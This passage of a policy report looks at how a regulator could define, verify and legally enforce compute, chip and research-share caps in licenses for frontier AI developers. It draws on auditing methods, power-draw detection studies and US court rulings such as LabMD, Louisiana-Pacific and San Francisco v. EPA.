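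|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, without training on the traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each report would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If the company has mislabelled 10% of that compute, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9^30). If it has mislabelled 2%, the chance is 45% per report, but at least one mislabelled project would almost certainly appear over a year of reports. The auditor would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabelled.

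Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They claim that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then, and physical monitoring of chips may help. A license has to state what the 6% is a percentage of. Under a 15% cap on research, a licensee that reports 15% could actually be using between 14.1% and 15.9% if the error is 6% of the reported figure, or between 9% and 21% if it is 6% of the whole fleet. In the second case, a licensee with 400,000 chips could hide 24,000 of them, and a regulator would have to set the reported limit at 9% to be sure of holding research to 15%.

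Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor the figures. Dean and Larsen want misreporting in such disclosures to carry legal liability, which a license could impose directly.

### What counts as capabilities research

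Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is difficult. Taken literally, their definition covers nearly everything, because even training a model to follow instructions safely makes it more useful.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition will match the real effect of each activity. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, but they ignore activities that use very little compute. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They make exceptions so companies can still do safety research and serve customers, and suggest dropping the ones for narrow safety and product work if those prove hard to judge.

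For a licensee already under sanction, the best rule is probably to count all compute as capabilities research unless it falls under a short, closed list of exceptions. The list would include serving outside customers, detecting misuse and running tests under an auditor's control. The table shows how this rule would apply to some awkward cases.

| Work | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking test that the licensee skipped | No | The auditor controls the test |
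| The same test on 40 training recipes, to choose the best | Yes | The results guide training |
| Software that makes answers cheaper | Yes | It also makes reinforcement learning cheaper |
| Studying how a model solves maths problems | Yes, unless an added exception for published safety work covers it | The findings could improve training |
| Fine-tuning a model for one hospital | Yes, unless the regulator approves it | The licensee could use the same method on its next model |
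| An internal agent writing payroll software | Yes | Checking every agent's task would cost more than the exception is worth |

Counting payroll work as research is clearly inaccurate, but the licensee knows the rule in advance, and the regulator can set the limit a little higher to allow for ordinary office work.

"Outside customer" needs a definition too. If a contractor buys access to the model, uses it to design better training methods and sells them to the licensee, the licensee has done research with compute labelled as customer use. The exception should cover only unaffiliated customers who aren't working on the licensee's models.

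Customer traffic causes a subtler problem when the licensee later trains on it. Suppose the licensee uses 14% of its fleet for research under a 15% cap, while customers use 62.5%. Six months later, it trains on conversations that used a tenth of the customers' compute. Dean and Larsen would count that traffic as capabilities compute, which adds 6.25 points and brings the total to just over 20%. The licensee has then broken the cap for the earlier period, even though its report for that period was truthful when filed.

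If only the conversations that enter the training data count, the licensee could also pick the best 1% of all customer traffic and add just 0.6 points, even though it needed the rest to choose from. The Commission counts rejected samples when a developer generates its own training data. But the licensee could fairly reply that its customers would have asked their questions anyway, so counting all the traffic would exaggerate the research effort.

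The license can avoid both difficulties by making the licensee designate in advance, with the customers' consent, the accounts whose traffic it may train on. The licensee would count all the compute that serves those accounts as research. It could never train on traffic from other accounts, or on summaries, paraphrases or ratings of that traffic, except that it could use reports of harmful answers to train the classifiers that detect misuse.

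## Checking compliance with compute and use limits

The licensee produces nearly all the records used to check these limits, including its chip-hours, the label on each job and the list of accounts whose traffic it may train on. A regulator has to compare those records with evidence that the licensee doesn't control. Most research on how to do this concerns treaties, which are harder to check than a domestic license because the inspected party is a state that may have chipmakers, cloud companies and police on its side.

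If the statute behind the license grants the usual powers of inspection, the regulator can compel records from the licensee, its cloud providers and its chip suppliers, and check whether the records match. It can also enter a data center without notice and question employees under oath, so lying is a crime even when breaching the license is only a regulatory matter.

The license can make cooperation with compliance checks a separate duty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, or as grounds to presume that the party has broken the main rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A cap needs such a provision because otherwise a licensee that used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^26 would do better to delete its logs than to show them.

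A domestic regulator can also trust more of the supply chain. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector who trusts a chip's own performance counters doesn't need external sensors to infer how much the chip computed. An American regulator has little reason to suspect that Nvidia altered its chips to help one customer cheat. It has more reason to be cautious with a licensee that designs its own chips, as Google does.

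### Four things to check

Suppose the licensee has 100,000 registered chips and reports one training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Under Baker and colleagues' proposed scheme, the regulator has to establish that the run took place as described, that it complied with the license, that the registered chips did no other large job, and that the licensee has no unregistered chips. A licensee that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so even perfect knowledge of the reported run does little to establish compliance if nobody has looked for a second one.

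The survey covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so it is better suited to checking a cap on training compute than a limit on internal use. A small team can use a barred model with too little compute for any physical measurement to detect, so the regulator relies mostly on access logs and people to check internal use.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could each, in principle, cover all four checks: security features in chips, devices that tap a cluster's network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They treat financial records only as a supplement, because a company can forge them. Forging them is much harder when the seller, the cloud provider and the power company hold their own copies and must produce them on demand, so a domestic regulator can reasonably start with these records.

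### Training logs and code

A training log records a run's progress step by step, and developers save versions of the model during the run. An auditor can use the log, the saved versions and the code to calculate the run's compute by either of the usual formulas.

To test whether the log is genuine, the auditor can pick segments at random, rerun each from the saved version at its start with the same code and data, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved version. If 5% of the segments are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Rerunning 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 10^24 FLOP, or 29 days on 1,000 chips at 40% utilization, so the segments should be short. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, and that the tests for this are still incomplete.

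Rerunning segments also can't reveal a run that the licensee left out of the log. To find one, the auditor has to account for all the chip-hours. Say 100,000 chips were active for 30 days, which makes 72 million chip-hours. The licensee attributes 40 million to customers and reports a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, a chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the run accounts for 21 million more. The remaining 11 million chip-hours are enough for another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

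The licensee may reply that its utilization was only 35%. The reported run would then have taken 24 million chip-hours, leaving 8 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that a developer worked about as efficiently as others have on similar jobs, which stops it from hiding a second run by claiming poor engineering. Under this rule, an honest licensee with a badly tuned cluster would be wrongly suspected unless it could show the auditor what went wrong.

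### Cloud bills and chip inventories

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so their invoices provide a record of compute use that the licensee didn't produce. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a larger role for these companies. A developer would notify the authorities before training a highly capable model, and its cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. A license could require the licensee to rent only from providers that agree to make this check.

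A cloud bill shows how long the chips were in use but not what they were used for, and it doesn't cover data centers that the licensee owns. Some large cloud companies hold shares in the developers that rent from them, but a duty to report would give providers a reason to be candid. As Baker and colleagues note, a provider is well placed to notice a violation on its own machines, so its silence may suggest complicity.

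For a cap on chip holdings, the main evidence is the record of sales and deliveries. An inspector can draw serial numbers from the register at random and ask to see those chips. If the licensee has moved 1% of them elsewhere, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. A cap on holdings is the easiest to verify, according to Baker and colleagues, because the inspector only has to rule out undeclared chips and doesn't need to know what the declared ones compute.

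Chips that another company bought or rented for the licensee won't appear in the licensee's own purchase records, though the payments might. Spreading a training run over many small sites makes the buildings harder to find, but somebody still has to buy the chips.

### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors in a data center can count chips, read power meters and check that no power supply bypasses the meters. If they visit during construction, they can also compare the building with its plans and look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

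Inspectors inside the company's offices may learn more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human auditors may find it largely trivial to spot forbidden training runs, because AI companies already monitor themselves extensively and most record their employees' screens. That seems optimistic if a company is trying to deceive its auditors, who see only the systems they know about. Still, these records are probably the best evidence of which engineers used a barred model, and for what.

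Large projects also have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting data center builders and technicians. They suggest regular private interviews of equal length with all relevant staff, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. The interviewer can show employees the company's declarations about their own work, so an engineer who spent 40 days on a run would notice if the declaration listed 25.

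Whistleblowers may never expose a violation that only a few loyal people know about, and projects could need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Financial rewards help to some extent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their tips help it collect, and Baker and colleagues report about $600 million in such awards in 2023. A breach of a cap might lead to a tighter cap and no fine, so an AI regulator would need to offer a fixed reward.

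### Features built into chips

Chips could in principle record the computations they run and sign the record, which would give the regulator the most direct evidence. The table separates the features that exist in 2026 from those that are still only designs.

| Feature | Status in 2026 | What it offers a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, such as power, temperature and clock speed | In use | A record of how busy each chip is, read through software that the licensee controls |
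| Secure boot | In use, though researchers have broken several versions | Some assurance that a chip runs only approved system software |
| Confidential computing | Available in recent chips | A way to test a private model without seeing it |
| Signed certificates for single jobs | A limited open-source version exists | Evidence that a model came from particular code and data |
| Certificates for every job, which the licensee can't suppress | Design | A complete account of a chip's work |
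| Tamper-resistant telemetry | Design | Readings that the licensee can't forge |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Design | Prevention of a breach, and a remote off switch that others could abuse |

Enforcing a cap depends most on tamper-resistant readouts and monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) confirms that neither exists yet. Without them, a licensee could replay the telemetry of a permitted job while running a forbidden one.

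The existing features also have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related technology. Software updates can't fix most hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Among the experts consulted for the UN brief, the most optimistic expected chip-based verification between states to reach production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

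A regulator can use confidential computing now for particular tests, but it shouldn't write a license condition that depends on features nobody has built. Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, avoid some of the problems because the regulator can choose and secure the devices. But the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips, and a tap is useless if the traffic is encrypted and the licensee withholds the key.

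### What power use reveals

When a large model is being trained, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the data center's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Answering customers' requests usually produces no such regular pattern.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham present a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. They had no recordings from a real facility with many chips, so they simulated the power traces. For each test, they generated 200 five-minute traces with a large training run and 200 in which the facility was answering requests instead. Both sets included some small training jobs in the background. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of the traces without a large run, the detector caught at least 96% of the large runs. The detector needs a meter that takes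 at least two readings a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at a facility with no large training run. The researchers also combined each day's results into a single test. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the combined test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%.

The second experiment used real measurements, but from a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

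The other 3% includes every kind of mistake, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Gargiulo and Kulp also added a rule to catch training that the classifier had labelled as inference. They tuned the rule to add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it added some on recordings held back from the tuning. A regulator would therefore need to measure false alarms at the licensee's own facility before relying on an alarm there.

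Disguising runs made them harder to detect in both experiments, but it also reduced the operator's speed or training efficiency. Over a simulated day, the first detector still caught at least 87% of disguised runs.

These methods detect training but don't measure the size of a run. The data-center detector also flags permitted fine-tuning and small training runs, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other repetitive work, such as testing models in bulk, could trigger it. The detector would suit a license that bars all training at a site reserved for customers. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the regulator could use an alarm only to decide where to investigate.

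Total energy use is a better guide to size, but still a rough one. The energy a chip uses per operation varies, so the same meter reading is consistent with many amounts of computation. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated the maximum amount of work that a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the work the machine could do at full speed in the number format the operator declared. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. With the strictest extra checks, which include rerunning the declared work, it fell to 0.059.

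Even 0.059 is a lot of compute for a large company. At full speed, 100,000 chips could perform 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and 5.9% of that is 1.9 × 10^26, nearly twice a cap of 10^26. For a licensee with 8,000 chips, the same share is 1.5 × 10^25, or 15% of the cap. These figures assume that the A100 result carries over to newer chips, which nobody has shown.

### A finding of breach with a 15% error

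Suppose a license caps a run at 10^26 FLOP, and 95% of the regulator's compute estimates fall within 15% of the true figure. The license could treat any estimate above 1.0 × 10^26 as a breach, or add a guard band and raise the threshold to 1.15 × 10^26. It could also keep the threshold at 1.0 × 10^26 but require a second, independent and equally accurate estimate to confirm the breach. The table gives the approximate chance of a breach finding under each rule.

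| True compute (FLOP) | One estimate above 1.0 × 10^26 | One estimate above 1.15 × 10^26 | Two estimates above 1.0 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × 10^26 | 25% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1.10 × 10^26 | 88% | 28% | 78% |
| 1.20 × 10^26 | 99% | 71% | 97% |
| 1.30 × 10^26 | Over 99% | 93% | Over 99% |

With the line at 1.0 × 10^26, the licensee bears the risk of error. A lawful run of 0.95 × 10^26 would be found in breach a quarter of the time. To cut that risk to 2.5%, a careful licensee would stop at about 0.87 × 10^26 and lose 13% of its allowance.

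With the line at 1.15, the public bears the risk of error, because a licensee can exceed the cap by 10% and still pass almost three times out of four. The table also assumes that errors are random, which they won't be if the licensee supplies the inputs. If the licensee can push the estimate to the bottom of its range, a run of 1.35 × 10^26 will be estimated at 1.15 × 10^26 and pass.

Corroboration reduces both kinds of error, but the regulator has to pay for a second investigation, and a real breach goes unpunished if there is no second source. The two estimates must also be independent. An estimate calculated from training logs and one based on the chip-hours in a cloud company's bills are nearly independent, provided the auditor doesn't reuse the utilization figure from the first estimate in the second. If the estimates share an error, the chance of a false finding at 0.95 × 10^26 rises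 back toward 25%.

The best rule is probably to find a violation if one estimate is above 1.15 × 10^26, or if an estimate between 1.0 and 1.15 × 10^26 is supported by a second estimate above 1.0 × 10^26. This rule catches a run of 1.10 × 10^26 about 81% of the time and wrongly flags a run of 0.95 × 10^26 about 6% of the time. If the licensee has destroyed the records needed for the second estimate, a first estimate above 1.0 × 10^26 should be enough.

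Baker and colleagues suggest responding to inconclusive evidence in steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause and finally a partial penalty. A partial penalty for a breach that the regulator can't prove would be hard to defend in a domestic court. A pause is easier to justify, but at $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips for two weeks costs $67 million, so the license should set a deadline for the investigation.

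### Checking during a run or afterwards

An audit after the run can draw on complete logs and the final bills, so it is the better basis for a finding, but it can't prevent a breach. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilization performs 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP each week. If the regulator checks a running total weekly, the licensee could pass the cap by up to 24% before anyone noticed. A daily check limits the excess to about 3.5%.

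Proposals for general oversight rely on slower reporting. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for confidential quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research, plus notice of material changes within four business days. With 100,000 chips, a licensee could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP between quarterly disclosures. Under the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, licensed private verifiers would monitor developers continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. For a capped licensee, the verifier should also have to alert the regulator the day a running total reaches, say, 80% of the cap.

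Baker and colleagues estimate that checking several times as often costs roughly several times as much. The regulator can save money by automating the daily compute total, which needs only chip counts and job records, and doing reruns and interviews only on random dates. The licensee should know the counting rules in advance, but not which segments the auditor will rerun or when the inspectors will arrive.

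### Protecting trade secrets

Model weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars, and an auditor who copies them could do more damage than the violation under investigation. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work. But that law doesn't stop a hacker from stealing files from a regulator's computer, so regulators should avoid holding the files where possible.

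One solution is a small, separate cluster, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The regulator supplies and secures the machines, while the licensee guards the room and controls what leaves it. The licensee loads its logs, code and saved models, and the auditor's program reruns its sample. The only output might be a "yes" or "no" on whether the run complied. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar data center for use between states, with both sides verifying the facility.

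A finding of breach needs more support than a "no" result from the cluster, because the licensee must be able to contest it and a court to review it. The cluster should therefore keep a full record of each calculation. The licensee's experts could examine the record there, and a judge could see the relevant parts under seal.

Confidential computing does a similar job without a separate building. The two sides agree on a program, each supplies encrypted data, and the chip releases only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. According to the UN brief, it probably can't withstand every attack by a state. That matters less when a regulator is checking one domestic company, though the weights would still be a target for foreign spies.

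An audit could also expose customers' confidential information. To check how much compute the licensee used to serve customers, an auditor may need to rerun some of their requests, which could contain medical records or legal advice. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests costs only about 0.01% as much as processing them, but many customers have contracts that forbid storage. The licensee could instead give the regulator a list of hashes, which don't reveal the text. The regulator would pick a few at random, and the licensee would keep only the matching requests, perhaps for a few days. Customers would have to agree to this in their contracts, and the auditor would need another way to check the traffic of those who refused.

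## What courts and regulators have required of enforceable limits

A regulator that has measured a breach may still have to persuade a judge that the license prohibited what the licensee did. No court appears to have ruled on a scaling cap for AI. The closest guidance comes from U.S. disputes over toxic waste, patient records, factory smoke and sewage, and from the Federal Reserve's limit on one bank's growth.

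### Fair notice

In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a $25,000 fine because General Electric (GE) could not have been expected to know how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interpreted its rules. The rules required companies to burn PCBs, toxic chemicals contained in the old electrical transformers that GE serviced at a plant in Georgia. GE flushed the transformers with a solvent, boiled the dirty solvent to separate out the PCBs, burned the PCBs and reused the solvent. EPA interpreted its rules as forbidding the boiling step. The court accepted that the rules could be read this way, but EPA's own offices had disagreed about what the rules meant.

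The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could tell from the rules and the agency's other public statements, with "ascertainable certainty", what the agency expected. A direct warning to the company before the violation also counts as notice.

Suppose a license caps training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP but doesn't mention recalculation, the repeated work that saves memory during training. Training the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP without recalculation and 2.4 × 10^25 with it. A court that followed the GE ruling might let the regulator count recalculation from then on but refuse to penalize the run already finished. The licensee would also keep the model, unless the license dealt with that separately.

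The regulator can avoid this by publishing its counting rules and answering written questions before a run starts. One office should give all the answers, and they should bind the regulator until it changes them with notice. Mintz (2016), a law professor, argues that ambiguous rules also weaken EPA's position in settlement negotiations. This matters here because a licensee would probably accept its first cap in a settlement.

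### Who decides what the words mean

EPA would have a harder time today because American courts now defer less to agencies, though how much they defer depends on which text is in dispute.

Courts decide what a statute means. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the practice, known as *Chevron* deference, of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If an AI statute allows "conditions on release" and the regulator uses it to cap the next training run, a court will decide for itself whether the statute permits that. The court may find the regulator's reasoning persuasive, and it must respect any discretion the statute delegates to the regulator.

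Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts still defer in some cases to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations. A judge must first try every ordinary method of interpretation and may defer only if the text is still genuinely ambiguous. Even then, the interpretation has to be reasonable, represent the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment. Courts don't defer to an interpretation that the agency invented for the lawsuit or one that takes the company by surprise.

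A license condition is not a statute or a general regulation, and some courts interpret pollution permits much as they would a contract. A regulator should therefore assume that courts will not defer to its reading of "training compute". It would do better to obtain express statutory power to cap compute, chips, capability and use, and to define the terms in the license itself.

### An order to be "reasonable"

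The billing manager at LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, unwittingly shared patients' names, birth dates and social security numbers, according to WBK's *Eleventh Circuit Invalidates FTC Cease and Desist Order Requiring “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Measures*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such data (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*). LabMD asked a federal appeals court to cancel the order, and the court did so in June 2018 in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, in an opinion by Judge Tjoflat.

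The court objected that the order "contains no prohibitions" and set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Orrick 2018). It didn't rule on whether the FTC could regulate data security in this way. To enforce the order, the FTC would ask a trial judge to punish LabMD for disobeying it and would call an expert to testify that a reasonable program includes some particular safeguard. LabMD would call another expert to deny it. The judge couldn't determine from the order which expert was right, and so would end up "managing the overhaul" of the company's security, in the opinion's words (quoted in Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific*).

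Most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar language, and Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) suggested that the agency might have to base future orders on the specific failures its investigators had found. An AI regulator can do the same. A condition such as "The licensee shall maintain a reasonable testing program" is likely to lead to a dispute between experts over what is reasonable. A judge can check compliance with "No employee may use a new model until the outside tester has filed its report" just by comparing the filing date with the access logs.

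The same problem affects the condition for ending a cap. The developer in the first section must stay under its limit until it "shows that its testing works", and experts could argue for years about whether it has. *LabMD* binds courts in only three southeastern states and concerns the FTC's powers, so a court elsewhere could be more lenient with an AI regulator, but that court would still need some way to tell whether the licensee had obeyed.

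### Limits on hours and limits on smoke

A specific number doesn't always make a limit enforceable. Louisiana-Pacific built two plants in Colorado that made waferboard, a wood panel. Federal law required a special permit to build any plant with the "potential to emit" 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year. The company had no such permit and argued that it didn't need one because its state permits limited each plant to between 78 and 116 tons a year of the two pollutants in dispute.

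In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp* (1987), Judge Arraj held that the state permits' limits on hours of operation, fuel burned and board produced reduced a plant's potential to emit, but their "blanket" limits on emissions did not. He reasoned that an investigator can verify hours and production from purchasing records, internal letters and the testimony of company officers, whereas compliance with an emissions total would be "virtually impossible to verify or enforce". If blanket limits counted, a company could also escape federal review by obtaining a well-worded state permit and then ignoring it.

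The evidence in the case supports his worry about measurement. For carbon monoxide at the Olathe plant, a state engineer calculated 78 tons a year, the company's consultant had once projected 320.5, and the state's notices implied 522.9. The man who tested the chimney swore that he had never done such a test and that his mistakes had raised the reading. After a trial in 1988, the court found that EPA had not proved its case on Olathe. It did find a violation at the other plant, Kremmling, and imposed a $65,000 penalty, according to EPA's *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation* (1988).

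The ruling is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. The state permits didn't exist when construction began, which was enough to defeat the company's argument, so Arraj discussed the two kinds of limit only as a further reason. He also gave EPA "great deference," which a judge today would not give so readily. The definition he was interpreting listed hours and materials but not emissions, and he didn't hold that the emission limits were void.

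EPA nevertheless built a policy on the ruling. Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, told the agency's regional offices that a limit must be "enforceable as a practical matter", and spelled out what that takes. Much of their advice carries over to a compute cap:

- The period should be short, generally no more than a month, so that the agency doesn't have to wait a year to find a violation. Where production varies unpredictably, a 12-month total recalculated every month is acceptable. A calendar-year total never is.
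- Each limit should stand alone, so that if one proves hard to monitor, the agency can still enforce the others.
- The permit should require the records that prove compliance, such as a log of operating hours.

A monthly limit would suit compute badly. A company-wide allowance of 9 × 10^25 FLOP a year averages 7.5 × 10^24 a month, but a lawful two-month run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP averages twice that. The rolling 12-month total recommended earlier fits the exception.

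Hunt and Seitz also warn of sham limits. In their example, the owner of a power unit designed to run continuously accepts a limit of 240 hours a year to avoid federal review. They advise investigators to check loan applications and shareholder reports for the owner's real plans. A licensee that accepts a cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP while promising investors a model thirty times larger within the year deserves the same scrutiny.

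EPA lost one of its claims through a drafting error. It notified Louisiana-Pacific that the Kremmling plant was an illegal modification of an older waste burner on the site, but the company had already dismantled the burner. The statute allowed a lawsuit only if the violation named in the notice continued for 30 days, and the alleged modification could not continue once the burner was gone. A similar clause in an AI statute could prevent enforcement of a compute cap, because a training run that broke the cap may be over before the regulator sends its notice. The law should treat such a run as a violation even after training has stopped.

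### Responsibility for the water itself

San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and stormwater from about 250,000 residents, and in heavy rain the system can overflow into the Pacific. In 2019, EPA added two terms to the plant's permit. The city could not "contribute to a violation of any applicable water quality standard" in the receiving water, or create pollution or nuisance as defined by state law, but neither term specified the steps it had to take to comply.

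In *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), five justices of the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act doesn't authorize "end-result" permit terms, which only name a result. Justice Alito wrote that a "limitation" is a restraint imposed from outside, whereas these terms leave the city to write its own restraints. He compared EPA to a teacher who is told to implement a mathematics standard and instructs the pupils to pass the test.

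Two arguments about the structure of the Act are more useful for AI. First, a discharger that follows its permit is deemed to comply with the Act, and that protection would mean little if a city could follow every instruction and still owe penalties because the water was polluted. In a separate suit over San Francisco's other plant, the government was seeking $10 billion. Second, the Act has no method for dividing blame when dozens of polluters share one body of water. Congress had abandoned an older law in 1972 partly because officials had to start from a polluted river and trace the pollution back to whoever caused it.

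Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misread the ordinary word "limitation." She reasoned that an airline can limit the weight of a suitcase without telling passengers what to pack, and a doctor can tell a patient to lose 20 pounds without prescribing a diet. She agreed that a term might be too vague or unreasonable to enforce, but would have had courts strike down such terms individually. The Bloomberg Law opinion article *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* warned that agencies may be unable to write specific enough conditions for every permit, which could leave the water less protected. In *City and County of San Francisco v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Ninth Circuit later vacated the two terms and sent the permit back to EPA.

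Under the ruling, EPA may still cap the quantity of a pollutant in a plant's discharge and require the plant to follow specified practices. Congress could write an AI statute that expressly allows end-result terms, though a licensee could still object that a particular term was too vague.

### What this means for compute and capability caps

Compute is like the fuel in Arraj's case and capability like the smoke. The table compares five possible license conditions with the terms these courts considered. The last column is a judgement about how an American court would probably respond to each condition.

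| License condition | Closest term in the cases | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 30,000 chips | Hours of operation | Enforceable from purchase records and inspections |
| No more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP per model | Fuel burned | Enforceable if the license says how to count |
| No use of a model that scores above 70% on a named test | Pollutant measured in the discharge | Enforceable, with more argument about the measurement |
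| No contribution to an increase in cyberattacks | Quality of the receiving water | Unenforceable unless the statute clearly allows it, and perhaps even then |
| A reasonable testing program | The LabMD order | Unenforceable if the court follows *LabMD* |

*San Francisco* does not imply that a capability cap is an illegal end-result term. Many polluters affect a river, so blame has to be divided among them, but a tester can examine one company's model on its own. A score on a named test describes what the licensee made, as a chemical reading describes what leaves the pipe. A license would raise the same problem as the river only if it made the company answer for real-world harm, to which rivals' models, customers' tools and human hackers also contribute.

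In other respects, a capability cap is harder on the licensee than a discharge limit. A plant operator who sees a bad reading can adjust the treatment that afternoon, whereas a developer learns a finished model's score only after spending months on it. Benchmark error also makes the score less certain. Suppose a licensee stays within its compute cap and follows every approved procedure, but its model scores 76% when the capability cap is 70%. Penalizing the licensee for that score would raise Alito's worry about a company that obeys every instruction and is punished anyway.

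The license can avoid this by penalizing the licensee only for failing to test on the scheduled dates, or for failing to pause and keep the model out of use when a score passes the limit. A high score then restricts the model automatically but isn't itself an offence. These duties are also as easy to verify as operating hours.

EPA's 1989 guidance, by Hunt and Seitz, offers some support for limiting results when limits on inputs won't work. It accepted emission limits as enforceable where officials couldn't sensibly set operating conditions for the pollution controls, provided that the limits covered short periods and the plant measured its emissions continuously. Nobody can specify training settings that guarantee a model will score below 70% on a capability test, so the same reasoning would favour a capability cap with frequent tests during training. The compute cap should remain a separate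 condition, so that it stays in force if a court rejects the test.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

None of these cases concerned a limit on a company's growth. The closest precedent for one is the Federal Reserve's action against Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks. The bank could continue all its existing business, including taking deposits and lending, but could not grow until its management improved. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo* describes this cap as the first punishment of its kind.

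Paragraph 5 of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) limited Wells Fargo's total consolidated assets to the figure it had reported for 31 December 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The paragraph defined both the limit and the quantity to compare with it by line number in a form that large bank holding companies already filed every quarter, so nobody had to invent a unit or argue about what counted as an asset. An AI regulator has no such form yet. It should create one, with a numbered line for each capped quantity, before it needs to penalize anyone.

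At the end of each quarter, the bank averaged its assets over that quarter and the one before. If it averaged $1.98 trillion in one quarter and $1.91 trillion in the next, its two-quarter average was $1.945 trillion and it complied. Averaging made sense for a bank because deposits arrive unpredictably and a bank can shrink again by selling assets.

Applying a chip cap to a two-quarter average would be dangerous, because the average would hide short rentals that a daily limit catches. A licensee that normally holds 14,000 chips under a cap of 30,000 could rent another 100,000 for 29 days, long enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and still average just under 30,000 over the two quarters. A two-quarter average would work better for a limit on the share of compute used for research, where a small excess in one month matters less.

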